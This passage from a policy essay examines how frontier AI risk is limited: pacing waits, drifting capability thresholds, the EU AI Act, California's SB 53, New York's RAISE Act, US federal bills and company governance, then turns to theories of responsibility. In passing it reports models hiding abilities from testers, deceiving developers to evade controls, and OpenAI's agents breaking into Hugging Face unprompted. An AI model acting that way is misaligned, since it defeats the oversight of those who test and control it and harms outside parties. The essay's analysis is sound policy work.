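The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Unlike a capability threshold, it doesn't depend on an accurate test score. It would apply to every covered model, including one that hid its abilities from testers or that the company had underestimated. But the wait only gives people time to examine the model, and someone would still have to decide what to do if the evidence is as ambiguous at the end as it was at the start.

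Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day trial wait. It also postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. These steps are evidence that he is serious about the proposal, though 14 days is much shorter than the wait he wants for everyone.

Critics doubt that Anthropic should set the terms. When Amodei published the first part of his argument in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Giving governments the power to block models partly answers this objection. Others think the plan is too weak. US Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls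 for AI Slowdown*. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum, but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

### Learning from experience or moving the line

Any of these limits will need revision, because nobody knows where danger begins. Suppose the developer with the 47% trigger tests a new model, which scores 52%. Its staff look more closely at the test, find that several tasks are much easier than real attacks, and conclude that danger begins at 70%, not 60%. They raise the trigger to 57%, which puts the model below it.

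The staff could well be right, and a company that refused to correct a threshold would be stuck with its first guess, which might as easily be too loose as too strict. But the staff looked for mistakes after an inconvenient result. If they never examine the test as closely when a model passes, they will mostly find errors that make the limit too strict, and over several years the limit will drift upwards even if every correction is honest.

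A company can reduce this bias by applying the old trigger to the model that prompted the review and the new one only to later models. It can also publish the model's result under both triggers. A stricter trigger can take effect immediately, since the company has little to gain from exaggerating a danger when doing so would delay its own products.

By this standard, OpenAI seems to have learned from the Hugging Face breach. The company had new evidence of harm, its changes were burdensome, and it judged Astra by the definition of Critical it had published in 2025. The standard is harder to apply to the rest of the framework's rewrite, because a new framework could add a level above Critical or redefine Critical so that fewer models reach it.

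Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause doesn't fit so well, because the company's main argument was about how competitors would behave. A model is just as capable of helping someone make a weapon if a rival has built a similar model.

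## Harm and capability thresholds written into law

Unlike a company's own thresholds, thresholds written into law can be changed only by a legislature. Several laws and bills now define an AI catastrophe in numbers, most often as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In California's law, the first to use these figures, they mainly determine which risks a developer has to write about. The figures do not limit how much risk a developer may take.

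### Defining a catastrophe and limiting a risk

A risk limit sets a maximum frequency for harm of a given size, such as HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. A definition of catastrophe gives only the size of the harm, so a developer can't tell whether a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe is allowed, or only 1 in a million.

Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance each year that one of its models, acting on its own, will carry out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property. The expected loss is $40 million a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 18%. Nobody can validate the estimate, and the true yearly chance could be 0.2% or 10%. All the laws and proposals below cover the company, because it is large enough and its model took enough computation to train.

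| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it measures | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute, then risk against the developer's own criteria | A fine, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training compute, then risk of a 50-person or $1 billion incident | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
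| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | A penalty, starting at up to $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill in committee | California's figures, plus a comparison of benefits and risks | Suspension by the Commerce Secretary |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | Whether the developer took reasonable care | Blocking a release, with a role for the courts |
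| AEGIS Act | Anthropic's private draft | Imminent risk above California's figures | Suspension by a federal judge |

### The EU's compute presumption and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The Act allows models above the threshold but requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

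The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a developer that signs must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether its model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with development, release or use.

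The Code also calls for risk modelling that uses "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets developers use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, but a catastrophe that has never happened is very hard to rule out conclusively with any method. A template for company frameworks that METR (2025) based partly on the Code includes "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size.

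The criterion the company chose therefore determines whether it can release the 2% model under the Code. If its limit is a 1% yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion, it has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. If its limit is 5%, it can release the model, unless it adds a safety margin. If it allowed for its estimate being three times too low, it would treat the 2% as 6%, which exceeds both limits. But it has no record of outcomes to show that a factor of three is enough.

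Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, so developers have good reason to take the Commission's view of acceptable risk seriously, even though the Code lets them define acceptable risk themselves.

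### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

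The definition of catastrophic risk has conditions beyond the two well-known numbers. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must contribute materially to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight. The requirement that there be no meaningful human oversight seems to exclude a $2 billion attack in which a criminal gang directs the model, though the definition would cover the same gang using the model to build a biological weapon.

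Information doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion makes a world without such models the baseline for marginal risk, so a developer can't use it by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

The example is designed to meet these conditions, since the model acts alone and destroys $2 billion of property. SB 53 doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether a 2% chance qualifies. If it does, the company must include the risk in its assessment, publish a summary and describe its safeguards. It can then release the model, because SB 53 sets no probability above which release is illegal and gives no state agency the power to block the release.

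The company can still break the law, because SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. If this company had promised never to release a model with more than a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, releasing one with a 2% chance could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor that promised nothing specific could release the same model without penalty. This gives companies a reason to keep their limits vague, although the maximum penalty is only a fortieth of the expected yearly loss.

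SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company wouldn't have violated this rule by honestly and reasonably estimating 2%, even if the true chance turned out to be 10%. This is fair to the company, but it means the law doesn't require the estimate to be accurate.

If the attack happened, the company would have 15 days after discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Many less harmful incidents don't have to be reported. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would apparently be reportable only if it met another condition, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way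 that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Advocates of stricter rules doubt that California can check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The compute threshold may also miss the models it was meant to cover. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, though some may still qualify if his figures exclude fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts towards the total. The framework and incident-reporting duties do not apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

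### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York came closer to limiting risk directly. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

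Under that version, a court might have had to decide whether a 2% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss was unreasonable. "Unreasonable" is vague, but including it would have made the size of the risk a legal question.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the compromise substituted much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. The compromise dropped the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk and the requirement for outside audits. Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) records.

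New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law and can write rules. Those rules might eventually address acceptable risk in more detail. For now, the 2% model would lead to much the same paperwork in both states.

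### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July with four co-sponsors. It uses California's compute threshold and its 50-person and $1 billion figures, but goes further by defining acceptable risk. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

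The 2% model passes this test if its benefits are worth more than $40 million a year. If they are worth $500 million, it would pass with any yearly chance of the attack below 25%, so it would still pass if the true chance were 10%. If they are worth $5 billion, it would pass even if the $2 billion loss were certain to happen every year. Comparing totals sets no upper limit on the risk, so HSE added one in Britain. The test also doesn't account for who bears the loss, since the benefits may go to the company and its customers while other people suffer the attack.

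The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to check whether their safeguards meet this standard. The evaluator would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't hire an evaluator, open its records or answer the report. It doesn't list failing to meet the acceptable level as a violation, though regulations written under the bill could make some corrections compulsory.

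A halt requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding that one exists, a provisional order can suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can carry up to ten years in prison.

It's unclear whether the 2% model would justify an order, because the bill sets no minimum probability for an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model is running, even if the attack may never happen. The company would reply that "imminent" must mean the attack is close, and that the chance of it during a 45-day order is only about 1 in 400.

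The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The court might uphold an order based on an unvalidated estimate if the Secretary explained the estimate carefully, because it would review whether the decision was reasonable, not whether the 2% figure was correct.

Two details could narrow the bill's reach. It covers help with weapons, including cyber weapons, only if that help "is not publicly available", so a developer might argue that a rival's free model already provides it. That argument would bring back the comparison with competitors that California's wording avoids. The bill would also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computation.

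### The Senate's duty of care

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a different approach, a duty of care. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also debating a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models.

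Under a duty of care, the 2% figure matters less than what the company could do to reduce the risk. If a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve the chance of an attack, it would save $20 million in expected losses, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. Even if the true chance were only 0.6%, the safeguard would save $6 million, more than it costs. If no affordable safeguard existed, the company might satisfy the duty even if it released the model at a 2% risk. Reuters couldn't determine what the senators would count as "reasonable".

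### Anthropic's AEGIS draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only when the danger is foreseeable, near-term and large enough to exceed California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order blocking the model, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

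The 2% model would probably stay on the market. Its possible harm is twice the dollar figure, but the government would have to convince a judge that a loss expected about once in 50 years is near-term. The company could point out that nobody has validated the estimate. That doubt would favour the company in court, although the same kind of doubt led to stronger safeguards under the "cannot rule out" rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

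Critics consider this bar too high. A model that threatens 40 lives or $900 million in damage falls below it, however certain the harm. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage on the required scale, so the government would have to act on a prediction, and nobody can validate predictions of catastrophe. By the time the evidence is strong enough for a judge, it may be too late, especially if a developer has published the model's weights. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also reports the objection that a company subject to the rules wrote them.

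Under AEGIS, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, while the FRONTIER Act would make them earn a licence by showing that they are independent of the AI industry and their methods are adequate. The News International reports that AEGIS would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and that Democrats have resisted such proposals.

On the size of the harm, Anthropic replies that its figures come from California law and that the draft leaves developers' liability intact. Both points have some merit. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency orders, so an objection to the numbers applies to that bill too. Victims could still sue, though only after the harm. But in California the figures determine what a company has to report, and in AEGIS they determine when the government may halt a model. A high figure is therefore more dangerous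 in AEGIS, where it can leave the public exposed to the harm itself, than in California, where it means the public gets less information.

The better argument for AEGIS is that a judge guards against an official suspending a company's main product for political reasons. According to The News International, US export controls abruptly forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July. A law could keep the judge but set a lower bar, for example by allowing a short suspension while the court examines weaker evidence.

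### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

The figures came out of a dispute in California over SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill set the damage threshold for many critical harms at $500 million and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law, and a California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

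Within about a year, legislators in two states had used damage thresholds of $500 million and $1 billion, and casualty thresholds of 50 and 100. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't explain either of the law's figures or estimate how likely such an incident is. The FRONTIER Act adopted the same figures, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no reason for them either. Lawmakers appear to have negotiated these round numbers and then copied them.

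Round numbers are common in law, and they do little damage in a reporting rule, where a threshold of 40 or 80 people would work nearly as well. They need a better justification when they determine whether the government can halt a model. Neither law provides for regular review of its harm figures. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets officials adjust its compute and financial thresholds, but not its harm figures.

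Encode, an advocacy group that the California Legislature (2025) lists as one of SB 53's three sources, wants more than disclosure. In September 2026, Encode and other organisations signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

### Congress after the midterm elections

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The original bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, including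 those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan's version would override only weaker state rules, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another House proposal, a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. This power wouldn't depend on a number of deaths or dollars. It could cover the 2% model, but officials would judge the acceptable level of risk in each case.

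Everett and Gold reported on 29 September 2026 that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz still hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate and suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he prefers "self-policing" and that in September he and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member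 voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

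## Who answers for the estimate, the limit and the decision to deploy

No law yet sets an acceptable level of risk, so AI companies set their own. Each release involves four jobs that separate people could do: building the risk model, checking it, setting the acceptance criterion and approving the release. In the invented cyber example, an analyst estimated $7 million a year in residual harm, and somebody chose a limit of $10 million. An executive in charge of both numbers could make almost any release meet the criterion by lowering the estimate or raising the limit, and outsiders would see only that the estimate was below the limit.

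### How the companies divide the work

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and the company can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. Their approval is necessary only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.

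It makes sense to require more signatures for the argument that a company can most easily abuse. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so would presumably help decide whether marginal risk had played a major role. The officer can also propose changes to the policy, though the board has to approve them. Staff can report violations to someone other than the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member.

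Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot hold up a decision. The chief executive or a designee accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision.

OpenAI's board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI (2025) states that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, would join the committee. The committee is a stronger check than an advisory group, but it has to find out about a problem before it can act. In November, OpenAI wrote only that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and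 overseen by the committee.

It has also become less clear who at OpenAI puts the whole risk estimate together. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different people lead the work on different dangers. Specialists probably judge their own subjects better, but somebody still has to look for dangers that involve several subjects.

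Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, has its staff write a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level for misuse. An "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). Outsiders can't tell from that phrase who the members are or whether they also answer for the product's commercial success. Google added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls that section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

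### What outside reviewers can see and stop

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic said in November 2026 that none of its models had passed the threshold, so the automatic requirement did not yet apply.

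Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. They see nearly the whole report and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't stop a release. They have 30 days to comment, and under the normal timetable the executives will already have decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, so that it ends before the board and the trust consider the report.

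In November 2026 OpenAI announced a different arrangement, in which researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire investigate its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved at different points in training. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing claims, for example that training did not encourage models to work against their developers.

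Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

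Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Access to staff matters especially for checking a risk model, because the model's worst errors may be scenarios the analysts left out. Assessors who see only documents the company selected are unlikely to find these scenarios, but an employee might mention one.

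Time also limits what outsiders can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

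The accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. But it has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Without an outside standard, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules. The controls could work perfectly even if the company's limit allowed ten times as much harm as the public would accept.

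### Taking the limit away from the developer

Touzet and colleagues outline a division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit before certifying an AI model for release. They offer this as one option and leave policymakers to set the limit, because they think that decision calls for democratic deliberation.

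| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Touzet and colleagues' option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the risk model | Its own experts | Its own safety staff | Its own staff | The developer |
| Checks it | Colleagues, sometimes outsiders | Advisory group, sometimes outsiders | Internal governance body | Independent experts |
| Sets the acceptance criterion | Executives propose, board approves | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | The company | Public authorities |
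| Approves release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, whom the board can overrule | Internal governance body | The regulator |

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also discussed having developers produce at least the basic risk model, which outsiders could then challenge or extend with their own information. They paid more attention to how the checking could go wrong. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit it, a restriction that would count against an arrangement like Accenture's. The paper also proposes research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one, and into having evaluators argue against the developer's case.

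Some participants liked the idea of an international body that would compare several independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. But governments have put pressure on that panel, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller technical body could work faster, but the public might trust it less, and companies might refuse to give it the information it needs.

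The developer knows most about its own system, so there is a good case for leaving the risk model with it. The case for letting it also set the acceptance criterion is much weaker, because knowing how a system works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much harm other people should bear. A criterion set by a public body wouldn't make the estimate more accurate, though. If a regulator certifies a system based on an unvalidated estimate, it shares responsibility for the decision to deploy, and its approval may make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

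### Harm within a limit set in good faith

Suppose the developer releases its model with an estimated $7 million in residual harm, and a gang uses it to cause $60 million in losses. Everyone at the company followed the procedure and believed the estimate. The gang is plainly to blame, but it's harder to say who at the company is responsible for making the attack easier.

When many people contribute to an organisation's decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Suppose five people each make a defensible choice that lowers the estimate by 30%. An analyst drops an unusual scenario, an expert gives a cautious answer about criminals' skill, and three others do something similar. Together they leave 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the original figure. Without those choices, the $7 million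 estimate would have been about $42 million, more than four times the limit. Yet each person can truthfully say that reversing their own choice alone would not have put the estimate over the limit.

Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contributed, and that the number of other people involved doesn't automatically reduce anyone's share. A company can make responsibility easier to assign by recording who made each choice and naming one person who accepts the total risk. OpenAI's framework does the second, assigning residual risk to the chief executive or a designee. That person's job includes looking for combined errors, so they can't reasonably blame the analyst for one.

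Machines that learn also make it harder to assign responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. He thought the makers of a machine that learns can't do this, which leaves a "responsibility gap" because it would be unfair to blame anyone for some of the harm it causes. The argument doesn't fit the gang very well, since human criminals chose to attack. It fits better when an AI system breaks into a company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

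One reply is to look at an earlier decision, which people did control. In an 1877 essay, the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about her condition but persuades himself that she is safe because she has survived so many voyages. She sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if she had arrived safely.

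The shipowner could have had his ship inspected, but no inspection can validate an AI developer's estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. This makes the developer's ignorance easier to excuse, but the developer is aware of that ignorance. A shipowner who knew that no inspection could settle whether his ship was safe would still need a good reason to take passengers, and he would owe them the truth about the risk.

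What the company has to answer for depends on why losses exceeded the estimate. If the estimate was right and the year was a bad one, the company had knowingly accepted some chance of a loss like this, so it has to defend its limit. If the analysts overlooked attacks through software suppliers despite earlier incidents, they and their reviewers have to answer for the estimate. If nobody could have foreseen the attack, the executive who approved the release still has to explain why it was right to go ahead knowing that nobody had validated the risk model.

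Someone who has to answer for a decision hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Every new aircraft and medicine has come into use before its dangers were fully known, and withholding a useful AI model can do harm too. The executive may have good reasons for the decision, for example that the benefits were large, that the safeguards would have helped even if the estimate was badly wrong, and that the company could withdraw the model within minutes. A company that has published its model's weights can't give the last reason.

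This reply identifies who has to explain a disaster, but it may not satisfy people's wish to blame someone in proportion to the harm. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher, writing about robots, called a similar mismatch a "retribution gap". If a release contributed to a million deaths, one executive's overconfidence would seem far too small a fault to match the harm. The public might then blame a junior analyst or the AI itself, and pay less attention to the people who set the limit.

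### What people exposed to the risk are owed

Criminals may use an AI model to attack a small firm whose owner has never used it. Nobody asked the owner to accept that risk, and asking everyone would be impossible. If each person could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could drive past anyone else's house.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a substitute for individual consent in 2003. He starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but most people benefit from a system of roads and traffic laws. By this standard, exposing people to a risk that complies with a limit is acceptable only if the limit belongs to an arrangement that gives them a fair share of the benefits.

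Limits on individual risk can almost completely miss the risk of a catastrophe that kills many people at once. Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. In a world of 8 billion, each person's risk of dying rises by an average of 1 in 80 million a year, which is 80 times smaller than the risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Yet the release adds 100 expected deaths a year, and any deaths would probably come in a single epidemic. The public as a whole has a strong claim to decide whether to run this risk, even though no single person has much of a complaint about it.

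People exposed to such a risk therefore seem to be owed at least an honest account of it and a say, through public institutions, in how large it is allowed to be. HSE's requirement that companies keep reducing even a tolerable risk would also give them a claim against a company that stops reducing the risk once it meets its limit. Whether victims are also owed money depends partly on liability law.

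### The Kalkar decision

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the clearest statement of when the public must bear the remaining risk. A farmer had challenged the permit for a fast breeder, a new kind of nuclear reactor, near his land at Kalkar. A lower court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional if it allowed such a reactor, so it asked the Constitutional Court to rule.

In August 1978 the court upheld the Act. It reasoned that a law requiring absolute certainty that every danger was ruled out would demand more knowledge than people can have, and would prohibit almost all technology. The court held that society has to make do with estimates based on practical reason, and that the remaining uncertainty is inescapable and all citizens have to bear it as a socially acceptable burden.

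The court was describing the risk that remains after demanding conditions have been met, which limits how far a company could quote it to defend its own inability to reduce the risk to zero. The Act allowed a permit only if the operator had taken the precautions that current science and technology required, and the court understood this to mean that serious damage had to be practically ruled out. If engineers could not build the necessary precautions, the authorities had to refuse the permit.

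AI companies set their limits differently. A developer that accepts up to $10 million a year in expected losses has identified a harm and decided to tolerate it, rather than being unable to foresee or exclude it. If the experts who put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% in some conditions are even roughly right, the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic isn't practically ruled out either. Several companies also let competitors' behaviour affect how much protection they provide, whereas under the Kalkar standard a rival's unsafe reactor would not have justified licensing another.

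The court also held that parliament had to make the fundamental decision about nuclear power, and might have to reconsider it if new developments undermined its basis. German legislators had required a permit and written down the standard for granting one, so the case doesn't show that a legislature accepts a danger on the public's behalf just by knowing about it and not forbidding it. For AI, the EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the court's condition, but it leaves developers to define acceptable risk.

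German authorities also kept the power to refuse a permit even when an operator met the safety conditions, and the court allowed this. The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s, but the state government withheld the final permit, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. When a private AI developer sets its own limit, there is usually no permit to withhold, and the people a release could affect have no equivalent of the farmer's lawsuit to challenge it beforehand.

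The Kalkar standard also has weaknesses. "Practical reason" doesn't specify a probability, so courts and regulators depend on experts to decide when a danger is remote enough to ignore, and the experts may be wrong. In referring to all citizens, the court also assumed that the people who bear the risk are the people whose parliament accepted it. That was not quite true even at Kalkar, where an accident could have spread radioactive material into the Netherlands. It is much less true of an AI model that a company in California releases worldwide, because most of the people who could be harmed have no vote anywhere that regulates the company.

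## Liability, safe harbours and insurance when harm occurs

People who can't challenge a release beforehand may still be able to sue if it harms them. They would usually rely on tort law, under which courts make one party compensate another for an injury or loss. Most such claims are for negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires the developer to pay even if it was careful. A safe harbour exempts the developer from paying if it met certain conditions.

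### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if:

B < P × L

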